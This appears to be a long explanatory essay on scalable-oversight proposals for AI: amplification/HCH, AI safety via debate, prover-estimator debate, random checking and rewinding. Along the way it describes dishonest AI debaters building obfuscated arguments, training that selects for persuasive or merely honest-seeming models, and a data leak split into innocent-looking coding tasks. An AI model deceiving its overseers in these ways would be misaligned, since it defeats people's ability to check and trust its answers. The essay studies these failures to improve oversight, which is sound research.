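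Yudkowsky's workers are copies of one clever person who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy exists for one day, long enough to learn algebra. Together they must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The simplest methods calculate the slope of the error and take a small step downhill. A program that also accounts for how the slope changes can take longer steps where the slope is steady and shorter ones where it changes quickly. For a network with a million weights, the full table of these changes, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing out the table by measuring how the slope changes along one direction at a time. A modest number of well-chosen directions is enough to find a good step.

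A reader may get the idea from the hillside, but nobody could design the method from it. Yudkowsky picked the example because he thought that no everyday comparison would let a person without calculus use the method in an engineering design, and that such a person would be very unlikely to think of one anyway.

Either some workers come to understand the method, or none do. Yudkowsky could not see how anyone would get from arithmetic to the method in a day. If none do, the workers are carrying out the steps of a program that does the inventing, and each has the role of "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". The intelligence is then in the program, and dividing the steps among workers doesn't explain how it got there.

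Christiano described people who live for a day and pass round one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment. In Searle's room, a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for answering Chinese symbols with others, and people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs one without understanding Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks instead that the room as a whole can understand Chinese, so what is true of the worker need not be true of the system. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's taste in food has no effect on what arrives. Yudkowsky feared that the workers' good intentions might likewise have no effect on what the bureaucracy does.

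His two possibilities leave out a middle course, in which each person understands part of the method. One worker could confirm that measuring a slope at two neighbouring points shows how it changes. Another could take that result on trust and use it to check the next step. Engineers build airliners this way, though no single engineer understands the whole aircraft. But the engineers work from a list of parts that somebody had to draw up, and a worker on her first day of algebra has no reason to ask how slopes change.

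Christiano made two replies. He agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time. This seems right for choosing where to live. A buyer who compares 20 features of 20 neighbourhoods in each of 200 cities has 80,000 things to look up. At 15 minutes each, that is about ten years of full-time work for one person, but 80,000 people could look them all up in 15 minutes.

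Yudkowsky doubted that longer thinking always helps. A Go program might choose somewhat better moves the longer it runs, up to a limit. A second program that learns to reach the first one's later conclusions immediately will save time, but it won't get past the limit. So amplification works only if the original worker could become very capable by thinking for long enough. He granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos might do well. But the training scheme gave each person only a day, because developers could not collect enough examples from people who each worked for a month.

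Christiano also replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and that experiments could settle this. He proposed looking for simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. He would not have used Yudkowsky's own example, inventing an optimisation method, because it was far beyond the machine learning of the time. The proposal is sensible, but every such experiment needs a decomposition, and a success would answer Yudkowsky only if the experimenters had not supplied the decomposition themselves.

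### People as transistors

Block pointed out that a person could stand in for each gate of an adder. The same is true of a whole computer, so people can divide up the work of any program a computer can run. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, notes that some versions of HCH can trivially be made to do things by having each person act as a transistor and feeding in a program for a general artificial intelligence. He adds that this is useless for making AI safe. It also doesn't answer Yudkowsky, whose challenge was to do without such a program.

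A less wasteful version uses the links that let Ought's participants pass on material without reading it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that each worker can perform one step of a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. The worker sees one square of the tape and has links to the squares on either side. She doesn't need to know what the program is for.

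Ought also explains meta-execution, Christiano's proposal for dividing the work even more finely. Another team decides what each worker should do next, and its members see the worker's question only through links they can open a piece at a time. An entrant in Christiano's contest for criticisms of his approach pointed out that this arrangement is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation. One link can hold the contents of a Turing machine's tape, and another the current position on it. The entrant accepted that a particular team might not have this ability, but suspected that any team able to answer general questions would.

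*Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of software that turned out to be able to run arbitrary programs, describes this ability as extremely common and often accidental. A team of workers therefore deserves very little credit for being able, in principle, to carry out the steps of a brilliant discovery, because the hard part is finding the program that sets out those steps.

If an outsider writes the program, the competence comes from the outsider. If the workers write it, Yudkowsky's question still applies, because people who have just learned algebra would have to write a program that can invent a method from advanced calculus. They could also try programs until one works. One reader hopeful about HCH cites an estimate that 100 rounds of distillation could correspond to 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰, and suggests that an organisation of that size could plausibly solve every problem in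 the universe. If each agent tested one candidate, they could cover every program 100 binary digits long, which is about 12 characters of ordinary text. A useful program for training neural networks is far longer, so even this many workers would need some guidance about which programs to try.

The same reader offers the immune system as a success for decomposition. Its cells defend the body although none of them knows what a disease is or how many bacteria are present, which makes it a good example of competence without understanding in the parts. But evolution arrived at this arrangement through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error on an enormous number of animals, and a team of workers has to get its arrangement from somewhere too.

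### What a team could decide in principle

Mathematical results about debate and amplification can look like an answer to Yudkowsky because they show that a weak judge or worker can help solve extremely hard problems. These results come from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the question.

A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size *n*, such as *n*³. For a question of size 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve. NP contains those for which such a procedure can check a proof that the answer is yes. PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE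 is much larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H, which takes a question *q* and the debaters' statements and returns a verdict. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. The symbol ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements in the debate | When the answer is yes | In words | Class |
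|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(*q*) | The judge says yes unaided | P |
| One | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | Alice can show the judge a convincing *x* | NP |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Alice has an *x* that survives every reply *y* | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with *q* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | Alice can win whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

Their theorem says that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that a debate between perfect players gives the right answer. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13):

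1. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. She says four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
2. She divides her three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. She divides the two into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the last one.
4. She has to name it, and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

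For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes only about 100 such steps, and the judge still only has to add and test one number. The debaters have to find the total, which would take on the order of 10¹⁵ steps by the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite. The debate gives the judge a reason to believe an answer he could never have worked out, but the ability to work it out belongs to Alice and Bob.

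A tree of workers can solve the same problem without expert debaters. Each worker divides her range in two, asks one colleague about each half and adds the replies. This takes only 100 levels, but the bottom level has 2¹⁰⁰ workers, each of whom tests one number. A debate is much shorter because it follows a single path through that tree. Irving and colleagues point out that PSPACE can be defined equivalently by games of polynomial length or by recursion of polynomial depth. They therefore expect debate and amplification to have similar power in theory.

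In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger proves that a form of amplification reaches PSPACE with an even simpler division of labour. Take a Turing machine that solves the problem, and write *c* for a full description of the machine at one moment, including its tape. Each worker follows the same rule:

- If the machine has stopped in *c*, report its answer.
- Otherwise, work out the machine's next description *c*′, ask a colleague about *c*′, and repeat the reply.

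The worker who sees the machine stop answers correctly. The worker one step earlier repeats that answer, so she is correct too, and the same holds for each earlier worker, back to the one who received the question. The tape has polynomial length, so every description is short enough to read and copy. Hubinger's later post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* extends the result to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. If the workers may exchange links to text of any length, the scheme reaches every problem that a Turing machine can decide.

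The proof is a mathematical version of Wentworth's point about transistors. Its workers carry out single steps of a program that the proof takes as given. It shows that a suitable rule for the workers exists for every problem in the class, but a team facing a new problem would still have to find the rule.

All these results also assume that the models play or answer perfectly. Irving and colleagues allow their models unlimited computing power, describe the results as "analogies only", and don't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They hope that nearly perfect debaters would be honest too, but call this hope far from a solid argument. They also knew of no theory showing that training would lead to perfect play. For example, two debaters might both learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any. One of them could then start lying again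 and win for a while.

One reader of Hubinger's post argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and perfect models would solve them, then nobody can build perfect models, and arguments about how they behave don't apply to the models people can build. Another reader replied that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can work out whether ten simple conditions can all hold at once, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP. Multiplying a trillion numbers is also beyond a person, even though that problem is in P. He still thought it useful to know what perfect models would do, as a guide to what training aims at. Both readers accept that the models people train will be imperfect.

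Later work has tried to remove the unlimited debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires both the honest debater and the judge to run in polynomial time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that the debaters in that version have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses the benefit of following a single path. But with a single path, a dishonest debater can divide an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both know that there is one.

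In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate, Alice divides the question and Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. They prove that Bob can compete with Alice, on average, with not much more computing power than she has. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which relies on this version, treats the existence of a suitably efficient pair of debaters as a claim that needs its own proof.

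An honest Alice can win only if her division is stable, meaning that small changes in Bob's estimates don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that needs 100 independent claims to all be true isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each claim from 99.9% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from about 90% to about 37%. Alice needs only one stable division, but if she can't find one, she loses even when her answer is right. The theorem relaxes the demand for unlimited computing power, but it still depends on Alice's ability to choose the division.

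### Ramanujan's street

Some people, including Alex Zhu in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, doubt that short, explicit steps could ever produce certain ideas. Zhu's example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results and often seemed to arrive at them suddenly.

The title uses a term that Christiano defines in *Towards formalizing universality*. One set of beliefs dominates another if an observer who knows both has nothing to gain from the second. If a team says that the chance of rain is 70% and a program says 20%, the observer should go with 70%. In symbols, with 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the team's and 𝔼² for the program's:

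𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here *X* is any bounded quantity and Φ is any reasonably simple fact about what the team and the program believe. The equation means that whatever such fact the observer learns, she expects *X* to be what the team expects. Christiano wanted to know whether large teams of people, given slightly more resources, could dominate any computation, or whether some reasoning works but is impossible for people to understand. Zhu's test case is an AI that proves theorems in Ramanujan's style. He accepts that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them, but he doubts that such steps could have produced the results.

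His example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem.

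A reader's reply beneath *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* makes the flash less mysterious by sketching how an experienced mathematician could get there. In full, the steps are:

1. The numbers on the left add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and those on the right to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2.
2. Setting these equal gives *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.
3. With *a* = 2*n* + 1 and *b* = 2*x*, this becomes *a*² − 2*b*² = 1, a case of what mathematicians call Pell's equation.
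4. The standard way to solve Pell's equation is with a continued fraction, here the one for the square root of 2. It produces the fractions 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, among others, and each of these four gives a solution *a*/*b*.
5. The last of them gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, the only answer in the range.

The reader thinks someone with Ramanujan's experience could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions almost instantly. Bruce Berndt, who worked through the notebooks Ramanujan filled before he went to Cambridge, is also convinced that nothing simply "came to" Ramanujan. Ramanujan had already written in a notebook that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways when he made his famous remark about it from his hospital bed.

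This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Ramanujan's reasoning had no steps, but it is less useful to a team of people who each have one day. A worker who knows some algebra can check steps 1 to 3, but only someone who has met Pell's equation has a reason to make the substitution in step 3. According to the reply, that knowledge comes from hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and anyone who could imitate today's best mathematicians could imitate Ramanujan. Both claims place the competence in workers who have already done the learning.

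A team that could not think like Ramanujan might still study an AI that does. Another reader supposes that the team would have to work out how the theorem-prover works and then reproduce its reasoning. Christiano had assumed that the team would need only modestly more resources than the program it was trying to match, but the reader thinks that untangling an opaque program could take vastly more, and might require new theory. Christiano also allows a less demanding approach, in which the team relies on an intuition because it has worked before. If a prover's hunches have repeatedly turned out to be provable, the team has some reason to believe the next one. The team then benefits from the prover's competence without having any of it, but could be misled if the prover was right only to win the team's trust.

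Christiano was more confident about creative ideas in general. A critic had asked how workers could reproduce ideas that come after months of thought, since people can't observe how their own minds found them. He answered that if an AI can learn to have such ideas by trial and error, amplification can include the same trial and error. The team would alternate between searching and training a model on the results, as AlphaGo Zero does. For example, a search for the right string of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 candidates. If the model correctly predicts whether each of the two choices for a digit leads to a solution, the team needs at most 40 questions.

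The critic still objected that a model might learn a shortcut for short strings that nobody can state, so a worker with a longer string couldn't apply it. Another participant suggested asking the model how promising each partial solution is, which works for some shortcuts but not all. On this account, an insight is what remains of a long search, stored by the model in a form that even the people using it may be unable to read.

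### Telling the candidates apart

Ramanujan's puzzle can also be solved without insight. A team of 451 people could each take one value of *n* from 50 to 500, work out *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and check whether it is a perfect square. The person with 288 would find the answer. A correct answer therefore doesn't show how much anyone understood. A team's competence can come from its workers, plan, stored knowledge, searching or scale, and each of these suggests a different experiment.

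| Possible source | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Give the same plan to less able workers, or to simple machines | The answers get worse |
| Plan | Keep the workers but make them devise their own plan | They fail at problems that they could solve with the old plan |
| Stored knowledge | Take away what they have learned or can look up | They fail, especially where the problem resembles old ones |
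| Search | Limit how many candidates they may try | Success falls with the limit |
| Scale | Give one worker the team's total time | She does as well as the team |

Calculators could replace the 451 people without any loss, so the result doesn't depend on the workers' intelligence. If only 100 of them, chosen at random, may try a value, their chance of finding the answer falls to about 22%, which suggests that the competence lies in the search. A mathematician who uses the continued fraction wouldn't be affected by that limit, but would struggle after forgetting Pell's equation. The mathematician's method also takes much less work on longer streets. There are only eight solutions up to a million houses, and the continued fraction gives all eight with a few minutes' arithmetic, while the search needs a million checks.

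One source of competence can also replace another. Suppose a research team writes out 100 million questions and the right sub-questions for each, and the workers in HCH only look up what to ask. The plan has then become stored knowledge, much as conversation did in the Aunt Bubbles machine. If the researchers instead write a manual and train a worker to apply it, some of the same competence moves into the worker. A test that changes only one thing could miss this, because a worker who has memorised the manual will do just as well without it.

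The competence can also come from the experimenters. For example, when language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle one move at a time, researchers had given them the rule for choosing each move. Success at such a task is evidence of how reliably workers follow a plan, but it is little evidence of whether they could find one.

Stored knowledge is especially hard to rule out with language models, which have read far more than any of Yudkowsky's workers could read in a day. If a team of them produced Hessian-free optimisation now, they might only be recalling it. A fair version of his challenge would use models trained only on text written before the method was published, or ask for a method that nobody has published yet. The experimenters would keep every question and answer and record how many approaches the team tried.

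They would also need to find out whether anyone on the team had come to understand the method. One way is to change the problem slightly, for example by making every measurement of the slope a little unreliable, and ask individual workers what will go wrong. If a worker who has read only her colleagues' notes can answer, the team found a way to explain the method to someone who started with arithmetic. If no worker can answer but the team still adapts the method correctly, Yudkowsky's second possibility is the better description, and the record of questions is where to look for the program the team was running.

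## Does trust in the workers extend to the whole?

If a team runs a program that none of its workers understands, none of them can tell what the program is for. This hardly matters when the program adds numbers, but it matters a great deal when people rely on the team's answers because they trust its workers.

### Harmless parts, harmful plan

Yudkowsky holds that an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands. Suppose kind and honest people carry out the steps of a Turing machine. Even if they are free to write a different symbol whenever they think it right, they can't steer the machine towards good ends, because they don't know what any symbol does.

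The same thing can happen with workers who understand their own tasks. Suppose somebody plans to copy customer data out of a company. They ask one worker for code that compresses a table, another for code that adds a hidden caption to a picture, and a third for code that uploads product pictures to the website. All three workers would refuse to leak data, but nobody has asked them to, because the leak happens only when the pieces of code are combined.

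Some properties carry over from parts to wholes. If a lorry carries 50 crates and each weighs less than 20 kilograms, the cargo weighs less than a tonne. Good intentions don't add up like this. Yudkowsky wanted to know what further assumption would make a system of aligned workers itself aligned, meaning that it pursues what its users want.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that the whole would be aligned because its parts were. He thinks harmful behaviour comes specifically from optimisation, which is a search through many possibilities for whatever scores best on some measure. If the measure differs from what people want, a powerful search will exploit the difference. His plan is to start with weak workers that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still together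 carry out a harmful search, and that this would put the scheme "back to square one".

A manager who asks a colleague for a summary gets the colleague's honest attempt. If she instead has a machine write a million summaries and keeps her favorite, she is selecting for what pleases her, even though nobody set out to flatter her.

One critic described how such a search could arise in iterated amplification. The person asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops when one offers a plan she likes. The next model learns to imitate the result, so training favours whatever produces likeable plans fastest. After a few rounds the models may be very good at winning her over, and she relies on those same models for the summaries that might have revealed the problem. Checking the models for signs of corruption doesn't necessarily help, because it also favours models that merely look honest.

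For Christiano's reply to succeed, somebody would have to show four things:

- The first workers do no harmful optimisation.
- Combining them makes them more capable without introducing any.
- Distillation produces copies that are at worst less able, rather than copies with different aims.
- All of this stays true as later models get harder tasks and more freedom. A spam filter, for example, is safe partly because it can't send messages.

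The third is difficult because tests usually check only for the result people asked for. In Yudkowsky's example, a program that solves a Rubik's cube but also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals passes every test of whether it can solve the cube. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would contain no such extras, but Christiano doesn't expect perfect imitation. He hopes that a more capable overseer with access to the model's reasoning could spot them, and that other techniques could find the situations where a model is most likely to go wrong. He called both problems hard, and he also has to assume that amplification works at all.

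So he rejects a bad argument for trusting the whole and proposes a research programme instead. His reply also makes the question more precise, because a critic now has to say where harmful optimisation would come from. Wentworth suggested a source that requires neither bad workers nor training.

### Messages that spread

Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores her question and replies with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping enough, the worker above her passes it on, and the next worker may do the same. An enormous tree will produce many such messages, and workers will have to choose which to pass on. Wentworth thinks the messages that reach the top will be the ones people find hardest to resist passing on. If so, the process will have selected for persuasiveness among a huge number of messages, even if every worker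 was honest.

In the tree of 88,573 workers, nine workers stand between the bottom and the top. If each has a 10% chance of passing on a dull stray remark, it reaches the top one time in a billion. If each has a 90% chance of passing on an alarming one, it reaches the top 39% of the time, and neither figure depends on whether the remark is true.

The workers have to check an alarm for its truth to affect whether it gets through. If each of the nine workers independently caught a false alarm half the time, only about one in 500 would get through. But in HCH all nine are copies of Hugh, so an argument that fools one will probably fool the next.

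Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected that Wentworth relied too much on what goes wrong in human institutions. Economists usually attribute the inefficiencies of firms and markets to people's different interests. Copies of one person who share a goal should have far fewer conflicts, and HCH also has unlimited free labour to coordinate their work. Wei Dai is sceptical of HCH, but he wanted to know why these advantages would still not be enough.

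Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have to work out whose contribution helped and whose did harm, as he had seen in small companies with well-meaning staff. Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another to report their outings honestly but still spent hours negotiating rules. They did better once each person paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of Covid, because the others couldn't easily judge how much an outing was worth to the person who wanted it. Wei Dai accepted that collecting information takes work, but thought this mattered less when labour is free.

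His objection works well against office politics but less well against persuasive messages, because their spread doesn't depend on a conflict of interests. But Wentworth didn't estimate how often a worker would pass on something she should have dropped, and the figures above show how much depends on that. He suspected that a team of his own copies would watch for such messages, but he distrusted the thought, since he expects that most people believe this about themselves and that most are wrong. He would be more hopeful if the workers could run experiments, which would test false claims against something other than the workers' opinions.

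### An opponent who gains by finding the lie

Another remedy is debate, which rewards someone for attacking a persuasive falsehood. Alice answers a question and Bob attacks her answer, until the point in dispute is small enough for a person to check. Training then rewards whichever one the person judges to be right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from programming. Alice writes a long change to a program, and Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice goes through the function line by line. Bob disputes a line that calls a library, Alice quotes the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number.

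This lets the judge examine a long program with very little work, but checking a version number doesn't show whether the rest of the code is sound. The judge has reason to trust the whole program only if Bob would have found a fault anywhere in it, so that trust depends on Bob's ability as well as his motive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have already used a similar method on a large scale for mathematical reasoning, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

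*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people debated physics problems. The researchers picked judges who did well on a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the real questions would be hard for them. Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, such as saying something vague and deciding what it meant only after hearing the reply.

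The remedy for vagueness was cross-examination. One can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has come under attack, so it can't adjust its meaning to defend that part. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer for a human debater. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several other tricks, but not for one they called obfuscated arguments.

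### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose an argument depends on all 1,000 of its steps. If each step is independently 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A careful reader could check any single step and find no good reason to doubt it, even though the argument probably fails.

A dishonest debater can build such an argument on purpose. Say that Alice has to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. She tosses a coin into a locked box and makes two claims:

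- Either the coin shows heads or the bridge is safe.
- Either the coin shows tails or the bridge is safe.

The coin can't show both heads and tails, so if both claims are true, the bridge must be safe. The bridge isn't safe, so exactly one claim is false, but only someone who can open the box knows which. Alice can defend each claim with two more, using a new coin. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. Each claim on its own is 99.9% likely to be true.

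Nobody would be fooled by the coin argument, but Barnes and Christiano explain how to do the same thing with statements that sound relevant. They also give a similar example from formal logic. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends both points in the same way. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

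Even if Bob knows the bridge is unsafe, he can say only that Alice's argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that was correct, and the judge would have trouble telling the two situations apart. A judge who read ten of the 1,024 claims at random would find the false one only about 1% of the time.

Honest debaters may not always be able to give a short argument, though it would help if they could. Experts often know things from long experience, and a layperson may not be able to follow their reasons. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

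Obfuscation affects amplification too. If a tree of workers divided the question about the bridge the way Alice does, each worker at the bottom could truthfully report that her claim was almost certainly true. The workers above would combine these reports and conclude that the bridge was safe. That answer would be wrong even though every worker was honest and competent at her own task.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search or so robust that only many mistakes could overturn it.

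### Betting instead of pointing

The original rules require Bob to point to the mistake. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask him only for probabilities, and Alice, the prover, has to bet against them:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob says how likely it is to be true.
2. Alice says whether his figure is too high, too low or about right. She also divides the claim into a few parts.
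3. Bob estimates how likely the parts are to be true, separately and together.
4. The scoring rule works out what these new estimates imply about the whole claim. If the result differs from his earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one part, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that part as the claim.
6. When the part is small enough, a person decides whether it is true, and the scoring rule compares this verdict with Bob's last figure.

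Alice's score in each round is:

weight × *a* × (*v* − *p*)

Here *p* is Bob's earlier probability, and *v* is the result his new estimates produce. At the end, *v* is instead the person's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). The value of *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weights increase from round to round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

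Bob can now deal with the coins. He says that the bridge has no chance of being safe, that each of Alice's first two claims is 50% likely, and that exactly one of them is true. These figures are consistent, so she gains nothing. By the tenth round he says that the current claim is 99.9% likely. If Alice bets that this is too low, she wins about 0.001 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses about 0.999 in the remaining one, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has defeated her argument without finding the flaw, because his probabilities accurately reflect what he doesn't know.

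The proof that Bob can keep up with Alice on average builds him by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever she could detect an error. The corrections depend on knowing the true answers, so nobody could build him this way in practice. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would still have to find him by training. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

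Suppose the bridge is safe, and Alice has a correct argument for this with 1,000 steps that all have to be true. Bob can falsely claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is 99.9% likely to be right. This fits his estimate that the bridge has no chance of being safe. That estimate is completely wrong, but his estimate for each step is off by only a thousandth. Even if Alice knows that every step is correct, she would win almost nothing by betting on any one of them.

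This is why Alice's division has to be stable. A division is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part's answer changes with a probability of at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*. For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, *ρ* is 1,000. It is much smaller if the question is whether most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the answer, so *ρ* is about 4. To deny the conclusion, Bob would have to give a probability that is off by about a quarter for at least one study, which is a large enough error for Alice to bet against.

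An earlier version of the main theorem wrongly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities (the probability of one part given the answers to others). Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and corrected it in the 2026 version by using the probability of each part on its own.

### Checking at random

Li and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found a simpler set of rules for the same kind of problem. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates how easily mistakes in the parts could change the conclusion. If the conclusion is too sensitive to them, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with that part until it reaches something a person can judge.

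In the example of the 99 studies, Bob picks one of the 66 that Alice says support the drug. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of her 66 answers are false too, so he has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one. If she had said that only 50 studies supported the drug, a single false answer could have changed the result, and Bob would have objected to the argument itself.

His chance of following the error all the way down a tree with *d* levels is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With three levels and a *ρ* of 4, one debate catches a false answer at least one time in 64. About 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time, and a person would judge only one small claim in each. Checking everything at the bottom of a three-level tree with 99 parts at every division would mean judging 970,299 claims.

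These rules give stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, because they work for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts, since any such method needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ of them. Better rules of debate therefore can't make it practical to check an argument that depends on 1,000 delicate steps, unless they use some further fact about how people judge or about the problem itself.

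### Who supplies the stable argument?

Each new version of debate has asked less of Bob, but none has removed the need for a capable Alice.

| Version | What an honest Alice must do | What Bob must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Answer the question and defend each part | Find the false part |
| Prover-estimator debate | Find a stable division and answer every part of it | Give probabilities that Alice can't profitably bet against |
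| Li and colleagues | Find a stable division and answer every part of it | Work out how much the conclusion depends on each part |

So the stability assumption brings back the competence that decomposition was supposed to explain. Someone has to see that a question about a drug can become a question about 99 studies, and has to be able to assess every study. The theorems assume this ability, so debate would be circular as an explanation of intelligence.

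It does much better as a safety measure, because the assumption affects only whether a true answer can win. If Alice can't find a stable division, she loses even when she is right, and her users have wasted their time. If she is lying, an unstable division doesn't help her win. Her users therefore need her skill at dividing questions to get useful answers, but they shouldn't have to trust it to avoid accepting false ones.

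It is unclear how often they would get useful answers. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong line can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work well if most important questions fell neatly into one of those two kinds, which the researchers call an optimistic hope. But an argument that a new AI system is safe might well depend on a long chain of informal steps, which would fit neither kind.

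The guarantee against lies also depends on Bob. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, point out that debate assumes one of the two models is truthful, although people need oversight most when they can't trust any model. Their method questions a single model and repeatedly returns it to a saved state, so that it can't adapt one answer to another. This resembles cross-examining a saved copy of a debater. In a small experiment, a program that recognises handwritten digits replaced the human judge. The checker typically asked this program roughly 76 questions, even for a computation that would otherwise have needed 67 million. The method doesn't need an honest opponent, but it works only if changing a small fraction of the answers would leave the result the same. The checker also needs a plan, already written down, of exactly how the computation combines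 the answers.

Theorists have also reduced the judge's work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure it by how many bits (ones and zeros) of a debate the judge has to read. For any problem that a circuit of a million gates can solve, 23 bits are enough. But a judge who misread one bit in a hundred would misread at least one of the 23 about a fifth of the time. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove that a few wrong verdicts can lead to large errors in what a model learns. They also describe cases where a debate between opponents isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

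The judge also has to be able to tell whether the answers to the parts would settle the question, and random checking can't replace that ability. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on how the answers settle it, and that people can easily verify this. For the drug, everyone has to agree that a majority of studies is the right test. If all 99 studies measured the wrong thing, Alice could answer truthfully about every one, and Bob could check as many answers as he liked without finding a lie. The people who answered sub-questions about gardening were in much the same position, because they needed to notice that none of those questions was about deception.

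## Can people split hard thinking into small pieces?

Somebody has to find a good way to divide a question before debaters and workers can use it. Ought, the non-profit that studied factored cognition, wanted to know how well people do when each has only a few minutes or sees only part of the problem.

### Programming in relay

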